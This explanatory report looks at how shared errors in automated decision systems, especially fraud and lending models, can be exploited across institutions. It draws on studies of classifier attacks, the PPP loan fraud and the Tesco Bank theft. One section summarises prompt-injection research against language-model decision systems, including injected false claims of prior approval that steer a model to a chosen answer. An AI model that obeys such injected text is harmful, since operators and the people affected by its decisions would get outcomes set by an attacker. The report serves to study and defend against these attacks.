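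A word that often changes a classifier's answer is closer to a reusable error than a set of changes fitted to one transaction. If any word in a 20-word message can be replaced with any of 30,000 others, the message has about 600,000 one-word variants, and a live platform would notice someone trying them all. An attacker who already knew which words often change the answer could skip most of that search. Xu and colleagues argue that malicious users could exploit this weakness to produce large numbers of misclassified texts efficiently.

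They built an attack that looks specifically for single-word changes. It succeeded more often than earlier methods, preserved the meaning of the sentence better, and needed less computation. They also built a defence and tested it on four data sets, using two language models as classifiers. The defence cut the success of their own attack by 30.4% on one model and 21.2% on the other, and reduced the success of attacks that change several words. So a defender can make exploitable words harder to find, but many of the attacks still worked.

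### Decisions made by language models

Some operators now use "decision models", mostly language models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The operator supplies a record, a question and the permitted answers, and the model returns its choice with a probability for each option. It might decide which team should handle a complaint, or whether a password found in public software is real. Because the model can't return anything outside the list, its output may look safe to act on automatically.

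Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested in *JevBreak* whether an outsider could control which answer a model chooses. The outsider can add text to one field of the record, such as a complaint the attacker filed, but cannot alter the question, the options or the original evidence. For each of 240 records from 16 tasks, they tried to make the model choose each of the wrong answers, which gave 990 targets for each of seven models.

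The attack uses another language model to write passages to add to the input, such as a false note that a reviewer has already settled the case. It keeps the passages that move the probabilities towards the desired answer, then combines and rewrites them, and removes any part that makes no difference. The attack counts as a success only if it produces the wrong answer again on a fresh call.

| Model | Correct without attack | Attacks that forced the chosen wrong answer | Records on which every wrong answer could be forced |
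| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| JEV 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The last two columns include only decisions that the model got right without an attack. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its resistance to the attack. The models clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate, but the attack's success rate was 19 percentage points higher on gpt-6-luna.

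Successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 calls, depending on the model, and cost between a fifth of a cent and two cents each. The campaign against all seven models cost $32.27, and the whole study, including additional tests, cost about $142. Kireev and colleagues needed thousands of calls for each transaction, far more than these attacks took, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

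The low price depends on the attacker seeing the model's probabilities, which every call returned but which someone who files a complaint would not normally receive. But an outsider who knew or could guess the operator's question and list of answers could rent or download the same model and test the attack in private, so that the operator would receive only a single submission.

Most of the texts that the search found were not strictly reusable errors, because each was written for one record and one wrong answer. Birur and colleagues did not test whether any of them worked on other records. They did test nine fixed templates that needed no search and only one call, which succeeded on 6.3% to 33.1% of targets on average, depending on the model. Against gpt-6-luna, a direct command to choose the wrong answer worked on only 1.2% of targets, but a template that added a false claim that the decision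 had already been approved worked on 68.2%. The attacker only had to fill in the answer and the name of the supposed authority. This is the clearest reusable error in any of these experiments, and testing only direct commands would have made the model look nearly immune.

The two versions of JEV, a commercial model, resisted the attack best. On records with at least five possible wrong answers, the attacker could force every wrong answer on only one of 105 records for version 1.13 and two of 105 for version 1.14. JEV did well when the added text had to contradict what the record plainly said. In sorting complaints, for example, the attack succeeded 3% to 9% of the time. But all seven models did badly when the added text could pass as extra information. When the task was to name the file that a software repair had changed, the attack succeeded at least 83% of the time on every model.

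Sending every answer with a probability below 0.85 to staff would catch most of the forced answers on four models, including both versions of JEV, where the attacker could steer at most 4.9% of confident decisions past the reviewers. The attacker could steer about one in five past them on decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5. The search stopped at its first success without trying to raise the model's confidence, so an attacker who kept searching might get more decisions past review. A reviewer who read one of these records would probably notice the attack, since the added text openly names the desired answer.

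### One success in a hundred

*JevBreak* uses a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change what a language model does by inserting text, sometimes hidden, into material the model will read. Prompt injection is a particular concern for AI agents because they read emails and web pages and then take actions such as sending messages or spending money.

Attack success rates vary widely between tests. Birur and colleagues cite a study by Wu and Lim, who inserted text into the results that an agent's software tools returned to JEV and succeeded 1.8% to 3.5% of the time. They also cite *JevOut*, which reports success rates of 61% to 73% for an attack that rewrites its text up to 64 times per decision. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so the gap can't be attributed to repeated rewriting alone.

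Even the low rates are a problem if attempts take little effort. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 20 independent tries at a 3.5% success rate, 38 at 1.8%, and 69 at 1%. An attacker who doesn't care which agent they fool can also send the same text to many at once. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of being fooled, the text will fool 100 on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

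Assuming that repeated attempts against a single target are independent can be badly wrong. The fixed templates succeeded on JEV 1.14 6.3% of the time on average. If every new attempt had that same chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 73% of the time. The full search succeeded on only 31.6% of targets, even though it could adjust its text as it went. Attacks probably fail on some records almost regardless of what the attacker adds, and succeed quickly on others. A low average success rate can therefore mean either that an attacker needs to keep trying or that they need to find vulnerable records.

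### Attacking a live system

A failed probe costs almost nothing in a laboratory. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains that card fraud is different because every probe needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money, and the payment system may block the card after a few suspicious purchases. If a stolen card costs $20 and lasts for five purchases, a search of 2,000 probes would use 400 cards and cost $8,000. At a profit of $125 per use, the attacker would have to use the resulting error 64 times to recover that cost.

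The answers are also less informative. An approved purchase does not prove that the attacker has found an error, because an investigator may look at it later and block the card. The attacker cannot see some of the features the system uses, such as the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal. Two cards with different histories can also get different answers for the same purchase, so what the attacker learns from one card may not apply to the other.

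Lunghi and colleagues point out that a large enough budget would remove several of these obstacles. An attacker with an unlimited supply of cards could use each one once, without waiting to see whether it gets blocked. They leave open how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. Attacks cost much less on a platform where anyone can open an account for free.

Hiding the model's probabilities might also help. On JEV 1.13, the attack's success rate was 62% when the initial probabilities gave the search a useful signal and 26% when rounding hid it. On gpt-6-luna, it was about 88% in both cases. The comparison may overstate the benefit for JEV, because rounding hid the signal only on the decisions where the model was most certain of its answer. Birur and colleagues did not test this directly by repeating the search with the probabilities removed. They did attack gpt-6-luna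 through an ordinary chat interface, where they had to estimate the probabilities by asking nine times. Attacks succeeded 76.5% of the time instead of 88.2%, and each success cost about seven times as much. But the interface also differed in other ways, so hidden probabilities may explain only part of the change.

They also suggest that limiting the number of calls would do little to stop an attacker, since 60 calls spread over a day can look like ordinary traffic. That is plausible if the attacker rents the model as a customer, but less so if the attacker has to send a company 60 versions of the same complaint, which the company is more likely to notice.

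Live systems also change while the attacker is studying them. Lunghi and colleagues note that fraud detectors keep adapting to customers' new habits, which may make the results of old probes misleading. But an update does not necessarily remove the errors. In a direct comparison of JEV 1.13 and 1.14, attackers could force 358 wrong answers on the older version. Using newly written text, they could still force 251 of those on the newer one. They could also force 57 wrong answers on JEV 1.14 that they could not force on JEV 1.13.

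A failed attempt on a live bank can lead to prosecution, and Carminati and colleagues consider their attack very risky for this reason. A thief who took a few large payments from one victim had about a 32% chance of avoiding all detection by the random forest. If the outcomes for different victims were independent, that chance would fall to about 10% for two victims and 1% for four. However, a bank that detects the fraud doesn't always identify the thief, especially when the payment comes from the victim's own infected device and goes to a money mule.

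## When do separate errors become one failure across many institutions?

The attacks so far have involved one lender or platform at a time. But a fraudster refused by one lender can apply to the next, so the damage an error can do also depends on whether other lenders make the same error.

### Five lenders and one profile

Suppose five lenders each have a 5% chance of missing a given fraudulent profile. If their models err independently, the chance that all five refuse it is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so at least one accepts it 22.6% of the time. If all five use the same model and threshold, they always give the same answer.

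| | Independent models | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one lender accepts | 22.6% | 5% |
| All five accept | about 1 in 3.2 million | 5% |
| Average acceptances per profile | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Profiles an attacker must try, on average, to find one that works | 4.4 | 20 |
| Lenders that accept a working profile, on average | 1.1 | 5 |

The average number of acceptances is the same in both markets, so you cannot tell from the lenders' error rates which kind of market they are in. An attacker can find an opening more easily when lenders differ, but gains more from it when they are alike. The search takes about 20 applications either way, so differences among lenders mainly reduce the number of profiles, such as stolen identities, that the attacker needs.

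In the earlier example, the attacker took $60 million from one lender in 30 days. With a profile that worked at five such lenders, the attacker would take $300 million. The loss could be just as large if the lenders used independent models, because the attacker could search for a separate error at each one. That would take about 100 probes instead of 20 and cost $5,000 instead of $1,000, which is trivial compared with the gain.

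Variety probably helps more by slowing the attacker down. If the five lenders use different models, the attacker has to search each one separately, and each lender can notice about 19 refused applications. If they share a model, the attacker can send four probes to each lender and then exploit the error at all five at once, unless the lenders warn one another. But a vendor that supplies all five could fix the error for all of them with one update.

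Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes. The important number for an attacker is the chance that a second lender will accept a profile the first accepted. This chance is 5% if the lenders' models are independent and 100% if they are identical.

### How often different systems make the same errors

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven data sets. It covered three systems for each of three tasks: recognizing emotions in faces, recognizing spoken commands and classifying the sentiment of a text. On every data set, all three systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

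On one set of 12,000 texts, the three systems had error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 0.3% of the texts, but they were all wrong on 6.5%. The other two systems were both wrong on 59% of the texts that the best system got wrong, compared with 2.7% under independence. Some of the overlap may come from texts that are hard for any system, but an attacker can use a shared error whatever its cause.

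Improving one system did little to remove the shared errors. Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on these texts between 2020 and 2021, but none were on texts that both competitors also got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, texts that every competitor also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have fixed but only about 10% of the errors it did fix. If lending models behave similarly, a lender that upgrades its model may mostly fix errors that attackers could not exploit at other lenders.

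Shared training data is one likely cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained for different prediction tasks on either the same records or different records from the same source, such as a set of 1,000 German credit records. Using the same records generally made the models fail on the same people more often, although their error rates barely changed. Sharing a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, it led to less overlap in the models' errors than training only on the photographs.

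*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers that all used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which probably used a mixture of screening methods.

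Decisions still differed between models from the same vendor. The researchers ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. The data also don't show which rejections were mistakes.

Language models from different companies also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Operators who all choose the best available models may therefore end up with similar errors even if they buy from different suppliers.

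Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each chose a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would leave out 0.3%. Much of that gap could reflect correct agreement about who was unsuitable, so it is weaker evidence of shared errors than the multiple-choice results.

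### Whether attackers can exploit the same error everywhere

These studies measured how often systems fail on ordinary cases. They did not test whether someone could find an error at one institution and use it at another, so that remains an inference, and it may be wrong. When every employer rejects the same person, the error resembles a false alarm, whereas a fraudster needs systems to miss the fraud. Two lenders with the same model may also set different thresholds, or one may phone the applicant's employer before lending.

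Some experiments in the previous section come closer to testing this. In the bank experiment by Carminati and colleagues, payments designed to pass one model were much more likely than ordinary frauds to get past a different one. The fixed templates in *JevBreak* also had some success against all seven models tested. But neither experiment sent the same fraud to several real institutions.

Security researchers use the term "class break" for a vulnerability that breaks a whole class of systems instead of just one (Schneier, 2016, *Class Breaks*). Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but a person who finds a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock may be able to make a card that opens every door, and can give the method to people with no skill.

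Schneier compares separate and shared failures to different insurance risks. Burglaries and house fires affect a few homes each year, while a flood affects the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Independent lenders face a risk more like burglary, while lenders that share a model face one more like flooding. He notes that the comparison is limited because attackers, unlike floods, adapt to the defences people build.

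### Why institutions share models anyway

A more accurate model can be the right choice for each institution even if it is bad for them as a group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple hiring market. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own judgement or an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the second firm usually has to take the runner-up. If it made its own ranking, it would have a fresh assessment of everyone who was left.

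Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that can each hire using their own judgement or a shared algorithm. They showed that, under fairly mild conditions and however good the firms' judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that both would choose even though they would hire better people on average without it. This can happen without an attacker or a sudden change in the market. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related hiring model that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave. Neither model includes fraud, but the result about incentives may also apply to lenders that face it. A lender that adopts a popular model benefits from its accuracy, while the added risk of a shared error falls partly on other lenders.

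*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual objections to shared algorithms are weaker than they look. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. That argument doesn't apply well to fraud, because the number of fraudulent loans isn't fixed. Five lenders that share an error may make more bad loans than five that don't.

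Hedden and Raghavan also discuss gaming, which means raising one's score without becoming a better candidate. They had often heard the worry that a single algorithm would encourage gaming, but had not seen it advanced in the literature. They accept that a simple shared algorithm might be easy to game, but point out that when firms use different algorithms, people can pick one firm and game its algorithm. An attacker could do the same with the five independent lenders.

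One remedy they discuss is to combine many algorithms into one that everybody uses. Suppose the five lenders pooled their independent models and approved an application only if at least three of the five accepted it. The chance of missing the fraudulent profile would fall from 5% to about 0.12%, or one in 860. Any profile that passed would work at all five lenders, but an attacker would have to search much longer to find one.

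That calculation depends on the models being independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 language models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Lenders would therefore need to measure how much their models' errors overlap before relying on a vote.

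### When differences between institutions help the attacker

Institutions can also fail together because their checks differ. To buy something online with a card, a customer enters the card number and usually other details, such as the expiry date, the three-digit security code or the billing address. Online shops normally allow a few wrong attempts because honest customers make typing mistakes. In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker could combine the attempts allowed by different shops to work out a card's complete details.

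They examined 400 of the most popular shopping sites and got usable information from 389.

| Details the site checked | Number of sites | Detail an attacker could guess there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card number and expiry date | 26 | Expiry date |
| Card number, expiry date and security code | 291 | Security code |
| All of these and the address | 25 | Digits of the address |
| 3D Secure, in which the card's bank authenticates the customer | 47 | None |

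The attack starts with a valid card number. Cards usually last up to 60 months, so there are at most 60 possible expiry dates. There are 1,000 possible security codes. Because some sites checked only the number and date, an attacker could find the date first and then use it to find the code on other sites, which takes at most 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 guesses. If every site had required both the date and the code, the attacker would have had to guess them together, which could take 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 attempts. Ali and colleagues concluded that the attack would have been close to impractical if all sites had made the same checks.

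The attack also relied on nobody counting failed attempts across sites. Most sites allowed six to ten attempts. At ten per site, an attacker needs 100 sites to try all 1,000 security codes, and 291 sites checked the code. Trying all 60,000 combinations would take 6,000 sites.

The researchers tested the attack on their own cards, including seven Visa cards. They recovered the expiry date, security code and address of every Visa card, and made more than 11,000 guesses at security codes without triggering any central limit. In one trial, they used the recovered details to send money to a contact in India, who collected it within 27 minutes. Mastercard's network, by contrast, detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even when they came through different sites.

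The individual shops had not done anything obviously wrong. They rejected wrong guesses, and nearly all of them limited the number of attempts. The weakness came from the combination of shops, so a shop that looked only at its own records might see only a customer who kept mistyping a number.

Even with uniform checks, an attacker who made ten attempts on each of the 342 vulnerable sites could try 3,420 of the 60,000 combinations for a card, or 5.7%. Any particular card would probably be safe, but someone with a large supply of card numbers might still find the missing details for about one in 18. Counting failed attempts across the whole network, as Mastercard did, addresses the problem more directly.

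Ali and colleagues reported their findings to Visa and 36 of the largest affected sites. Four weeks later, eight of the 36 sites had changed their checks. Two of the eight had added an address check, which the researchers thought was a mistake because it gave attackers another detail to guess. A shop that improves its own security can therefore weaken the whole system. A shop that limits attempts more strictly also achieves little if attackers can still guess on enough other sites.

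Visa responded that the research did not account for its fraud prevention systems, according to Threatpost. Ali replied that the work showed how advanced attackers could get through Visa's layers of protection. The guessing succeeded on live sites, so whatever protection was active did not stop it. But a test on seven cards can't show how Visa would have reacted to an attack on thousands of customers.

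### The theft from Tesco Bank

In November 2016, shortly before the research became public, thieves attacked customers of Tesco Bank in the UK. Newcastle University's press release about the research, *Six seconds to hack a credit card* (2016), reported that investigators believed the thieves had probably used the guessing attack. But Ali, the lead researcher, told Threatpost, "We don't have enough evidence to support this claim."

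The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the bank £16.4 million (*Final Notice*, 2018). The FCA found that the attackers had exploited weaknesses in the design of the bank's debit card, its financial crime controls and its financial crime team. They took £2.26 million over 48 hours in what the regulator called a "largely avoidable" incident.

Simmons & Simmons' *FCA fine Tesco Bank £16.4 million for failures in 2016 cyber-attack* (2018), a law firm's summary, explains that the attackers used an algorithm to generate authentic Tesco Bank card numbers and then made thousands of unauthorized transactions. Generating card numbers is also a kind of guesswork, but it does not show that the attackers found the other details by spreading guesses across shops, so the claim that they used the method from the Newcastle research remains unproven.

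The attack affected 8,261 of 131,000 personal current accounts, or about 6%. But Tesco Bank (2018) reported that 34 transactions took money from customers' accounts, while other customers had their normal service disrupted, and that the thieves stole no customer data. According to WilmerHale's *Final Notice in Tesco Personal Finance Plc* (2018), the attack began early on a Saturday and normal banking resumed the following Wednesday. The thieves repeatedly exploited weaknesses at one bank. The theft does not meet the stricter definition of a systemic failure, because the bank kept operating and the weaknesses did not spread through the banking system.

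### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial authorities have recently become concerned about how attackers could use the most capable AI models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned that such models "may sharply increase cyber risks". It added that institutions could create further problems if they rushed to patch their software.

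Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and Governor of the Bank of England, repeated the warning in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, which the board published on 31 August 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). He wrote that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the market (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He was especially concerned about "highly concentrated third-party service providers", since many institutions depend on the same few companies.

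*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), argues that AI is speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities and potentially their exploitation. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, reaches a similar view in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It finds consistent evidence that frontier AI models can discover many vulnerabilities, a significant proportion of them serious, but acknowledges that data on their real-world use are limited.

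These warnings are mostly about attackers using AI to break into software that many banks share. A fraudster who knows which false application a lending model will approve does not need to break into anything. The concern about concentration still applies, because either kind of attack could reach many institutions through one supplier. But none of the warnings describes an actual case of someone using one error in a shared decision model against several institutions. Lenders can also share a weakness without sharing a model, as they did when they followed the same government rules for pandemic loans.

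## What happened when automated lending was attacked?

In March 2020, Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) to lend to small businesses during the pandemic. It offered forgivable loans of up to $10 million at low interest and without collateral. The program lent nearly $800 billion before it closed in May 2021, more than any earlier US program to support small businesses. Staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which had a Democratic majority, concluded in a report that at least tens of billions of dollars had probably gone to fraudulent or ineligible applicants.

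### Who lent and who bore the loss

The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that ran the PPP, relied on nearly 5,500 private lenders to take applications, decide on them and pay out the money. Lenders had to confirm that they had received the borrower's certifications and information showing that it had paid staff around 15 February 2020. They also had to confirm its average monthly payroll costs and follow the usual rules against money laundering. They did not have to judge whether the borrower could repay, as lenders in the SBA's ordinary loan scheme do.

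If a loan went bad, the government took the loss. A risk manager at Kabbage, an online lender, explained to his fraud team why they were checking less than usual: "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk."

The SBA paid lenders a fee on every loan, and lenders often shared it with the companies that processed applications for them. In December 2020, Congress made small loans much more profitable. The table shows the fees for four loan sizes, based on the rules in the subcommittee's report.

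| Size of loan | Fee under the first rules | Fee from the end of December 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $250 | $2,500 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Suppose a lender in 2021 would earn a $2,500 fee for approving a $20,000 loan application that has a probability p of being fraudulent. If the lender had to cover the loss from fraud, approval would cost it p × $20,000 on average, so it should refuse when p is above 12.5%. If the government covers the loss, a lender that cares only about fees has no reason to refuse anybody, however good its software is at spotting fraud. Real lenders did turn some applicants away, because they also had to think about their reputations and the chance of an investigation.

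### How fintech companies approved the loans

Many of the loans went through fintechs, companies that provide financial services mainly through apps and websites. The head of one industry group promised that fintechs would assess loans "using algorithms at speed and scale". John M. Griffin told a House subcommittee in 2022 that fintechs made less than 5% of the loans in the first round and more than 80% by May 2021 (*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*).

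Two little-known fintechs, Womply and Blueacorn, handled nearly one in three of the loans funded in 2021. Womply's partners paid it more than $2 billion to screen applicants through a product called "PPP Fast Lane". One partner warned Womply that some applications it passed on contained obviously fraudulent information. Others described its systems as "put together with duct tape and gum".

Blueacorn had promised its own advanced software, but the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that it used off-the-shelf fraud screening and many contractors. Former reviewers said they had received no training in recognizing fake identity documents and had started submitting loans in their first minute at work. Managers told them each application should take less than 30 seconds. Blueacorn reviewed 1.7 million loans and collected over $1 billion in fees, but spent $8.6 million on preventing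 fraud, or about $5 per loan.

A person often looked at the application, so these decisions were not purely automated. But a reviewer with 30 seconds and no training can do little more than confirm that the right files are attached.

Kabbage, which handled over 310,000 loans, cut its risk and account review teams by about half between May and June 2020, while fraud was rising. One employee told her supervisor that the company was "wildly" underestimating fraud. Kabbage's documents show that it approved loans to fake farms. The news organization ProPublica traced 378 Kabbage loans, worth $7 million in total, to businesses that did not exist, according to Banking Dive.

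### How researchers looked for fraud

The most thorough study of the loans is by Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* They used public records to look for four main signs that a borrower had given false information:

- The borrower claimed to be a company but did not appear properly in state business registers.
- Several businesses at the same residential address received loans.
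- The size of the loan implied that employees earned far more than the local average for their industry.
- The number of jobs differed greatly from the number that the borrower had reported to another relief program at about the same time.

The last check worked because borrowers could gain by lying differently on the two applications. Many claimed to have ten employees when they applied for an advance from the other program, but reported only themselves when they applied for a PPP loan.

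Of 11.5 million loans, 1.41 million had at least one of these signs. These flagged loans made up about 12% of the total and were worth $64.2 billion. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the McCombs School of Business at Griffin and Kruger's university, puts the share at 23% for fintech lenders. The House report adds that fintech loans were over three times as likely as traditional ones to have a main sign, which implies a rate below 8% at traditional lenders.

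Griffin told Congress that fintech loans were "6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent", which goes further than the evidence. The House report's account of the same research links this ratio to loans that had both a main warning sign and a second kind of warning sign.

The researchers checked the four signs against seven further measures. One compared the number of loans with census counts of businesses. If the census counts 10 farms in a county and 30 farms there receive loans, at least 20 of the loans look doubtful. By this method, 39.3% of fintech loans were in excess of the census counts. The census figures were from 2019 and may have missed some very small firms, but they are unlikely to have missed that many.

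Another measure used the program's $100,000 limit on the pay counted per employee. The share of loans with warning signs rose as claimed pay approached that limit, and rose much more steeply at fintech lenders, as one would expect if people were inventing salaries to get the largest possible loan. Fintech borrowers were also more than 3.4 times as likely to have a felony record.

Many loans also shared the same unlikely details. In downtown Chicago, 938 borrowers each received exactly $20,000 for "miscellaneous crop farming", a total of $18.8 million. If lenders made all of these loans under the later fee rules, they earned up to $2.3 million from them. The repeated details look very much like a reusable error, in which people copied an application that had already worked. Griffin took such patterns as a sign that the method had spread through criminal networks.

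Police recordings from Florida support that interpretation. One gang member asked another to show him Blueacorn, and another said that "everybody in the hood" was using Womply. They could hear from other people which website paid, so they did not need to understand a model or probe it many times.

### Objections to the estimates

In an early draft of the study, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021) say that each warning sign makes a loan suspicious but is not definitive on its own. For example, two sisters who live together and each run a small business could both get loans honestly, but their shared address would still count as a warning sign. The draft also discloses that Griffin owns firms that investigate financial fraud and help recover money, so he has a business interest in the subject.

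The estimate could also be too low. The four signs don't show whether a business needed the loan or spent the money as the rules required. The suspicious total rises to $117.3 billion if the limit on plausible pay is slightly stricter and the loans in excess of the census counts are included.

The SBA also flagged nearly 2.3 million loans, worth at least $189 billion, for further review between August 2020 and September 2021. Nearly 800,000 of the flags were for businesses that seemed not to have existed by the required date. The SBA's flags covered eligibility problems as well as possible fraud, and some meant only that a loan deserved a closer look, so the $189 billion is not an estimate of fraud either.

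Federal prosecutors have proved much less fraud. By October 2022, they had charged about 1,850 people in pandemic fraud cases with alleged losses of about $1.6 billion, 2.5% of the researchers' $64.2 billion. But prosecutors can pursue only a small share of over a million suspicious loans averaging about $45,000. Meanwhile, the SBA was forgiving over 90% of the suspicious loans, about the same rate as for other loans.

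Fintechs also reached businesses that banks had neglected. Griffin and colleagues cite research showing that fintechs lent more in areas with fewer bank branches, lower incomes and larger minority populations, and were more likely to lend to Black-owned businesses. A stricter lender might have turned away many of these borrowers, some of whom had untidy records and no payroll department.

The gap between fintechs and banks remained when the researchers compared similar types of borrower and adjusted for many features of the loans. But they could not adjust for factors missing from the public data, such as whether the lender already knew the customer, so differences between borrowers might still explain part of the gap.

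### How much was due to automation?

Kabbage's head of policy blamed the SBA's rules for the fraud. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes a similar argument in *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure*. It says lenders had no incentive to look carefully at risks because they would get their money back regardless.

The rules and guarantees can explain why the program as a whole had so much fraud, but not by themselves why lenders differed, since all of them worked under the same rules. Ten large fintechs had warning signs on more than 25% of their loans, while Square and Intuit, also fintechs, had some of the lowest rates of any lender. Griffin concluded that online lending "in and of itself does not appear to be the problem".

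Square and Intuit already had many business customers and reputations to protect. An existing customer's records can show whether a business was trading before the pandemic, which is hard for a stranger to fake at short notice. Square and Intuit's low rates may reflect better information and stronger incentives more than better software. They might also have had fewer fraudulent applicants because fraudsters went to companies known to pay.

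The fintech Bluevine saw a lot of fraud at first. Its partner, Celtic Bank, kept checking Bluevine's controls and pushed it to add new screening software and more manual review. Fraud incidents then fell steeply, and the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis thought these changes were probably part of the reason. Because Bluevine added the software and the manual review together, it is unclear which helped more.

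The researchers' checks are further evidence that automation was not the main problem. They used software to match loans with business registers, addresses and census data, and a lender could have automated the register check too. Some of the other checks would have been harder for a single lender, which could not see other lenders' loans. The SBA was better placed to notice anomalies such as 938 crop farms in the middle of Chicago.

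The SBA was slow to set up the necessary controls. Its Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, warned on the day lending began that similar programs with few document requirements had led to improper approvals. In May 2022, the Inspector General reported that the SBA had never put one office in charge of managing fraud risk across the program.

The need to get money out fast in an emergency is a better defence of the losses in spring 2020 than of those in 2021. According to the 2023 study by Griffin and colleagues, suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times the level at the start of the program. In the program's last month, 25% of fintech loans had warning signs, even though the SBA had added compliance checks for new applications.

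Around the start of 2021, fees on small loans went up and new fintechs joined. By then, fraudsters had also had months to learn what worked. The available data can't separate these effects. Lenders with high rates of suspicious loans in 2020 also lent more in 2021, so their growth accounts for part of the rise.

On this evidence, weak rules and badly designed incentives caused more of the damage than automation did. Automation contributed by letting a few companies with few staff process millions of applications, so attackers didn't have to repeat a trick at many different banks.

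### Was the program a systemic failure?

The PPP comes close to meeting all three conditions for a systemic failure. Its lenders shared a flaw in that they could pay out on unverified documents and leave the loss to the government. Applicants probably exploited this flaw over a million times, and it went unfixed for most of the 14 months between the first loans and the last.

The third condition, that the program stopped doing its job, is harder to satisfy. About 88% of the loans had none of the four main signs, and millions of real businesses received money. Suspicious loans accounted for 8% of the total by the narrower estimate and 15% by the wider one. Some economists think the program did its job badly, and the 2021 draft by Griffin and colleagues cites an estimate of $377,000 for each job saved. But much of that cost came from lending to genuine firms that would have kept their workers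 anyway, not from fraud.

The PPP suffered enormous and repeated fraud but kept working for most of its borrowers. A lender using its own money would soon have had to stop if it lost 8% of everything it lent and earned a few percent in fees. The government's guarantee protected the program from collapse and also let the fraud continue.

### Lenders that risk their own money

Private lenders that bear their own losses have more reason to look for reusable errors, but attackers still find them. Apps in Africa and elsewhere offer small loans to people without a credit history, scoring them on how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied one such lender for several months. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data and work out how its algorithm approved loans, then took $30,000 in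 one day and disappeared.

This theft closely resembles the invented attack on a lender earlier in the report, with a long search followed by rapid use. He needed only a day, so a short exposure window may not be enough protection. A theft of that size is unlikely to stop a lender from operating, so it does not meet the third condition for a systemic failure.

Some fraudsters build a good credit history for a fake borrower instead of studying the lending model. In synthetic identity fraud, they combine real and invented details, such as a genuine identity number and a made-up name, into a false identity. They take out small loans or credit cards under that identity and repay them for months or years. Once the credit score is high enough, they borrow as much as possible and stop paying.

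The score is then wrong even though the repayment record behind it is real, since the fraudster has paid to build that record instead of faking it. Building such records is expensive and slow. Suppose each invented borrower costs $500 to maintain for a year and then brings in $10,000. To take $60 million, as in the earlier example, a fraudster would have to maintain 6,000 of these borrowers for a year before seeing any profit.

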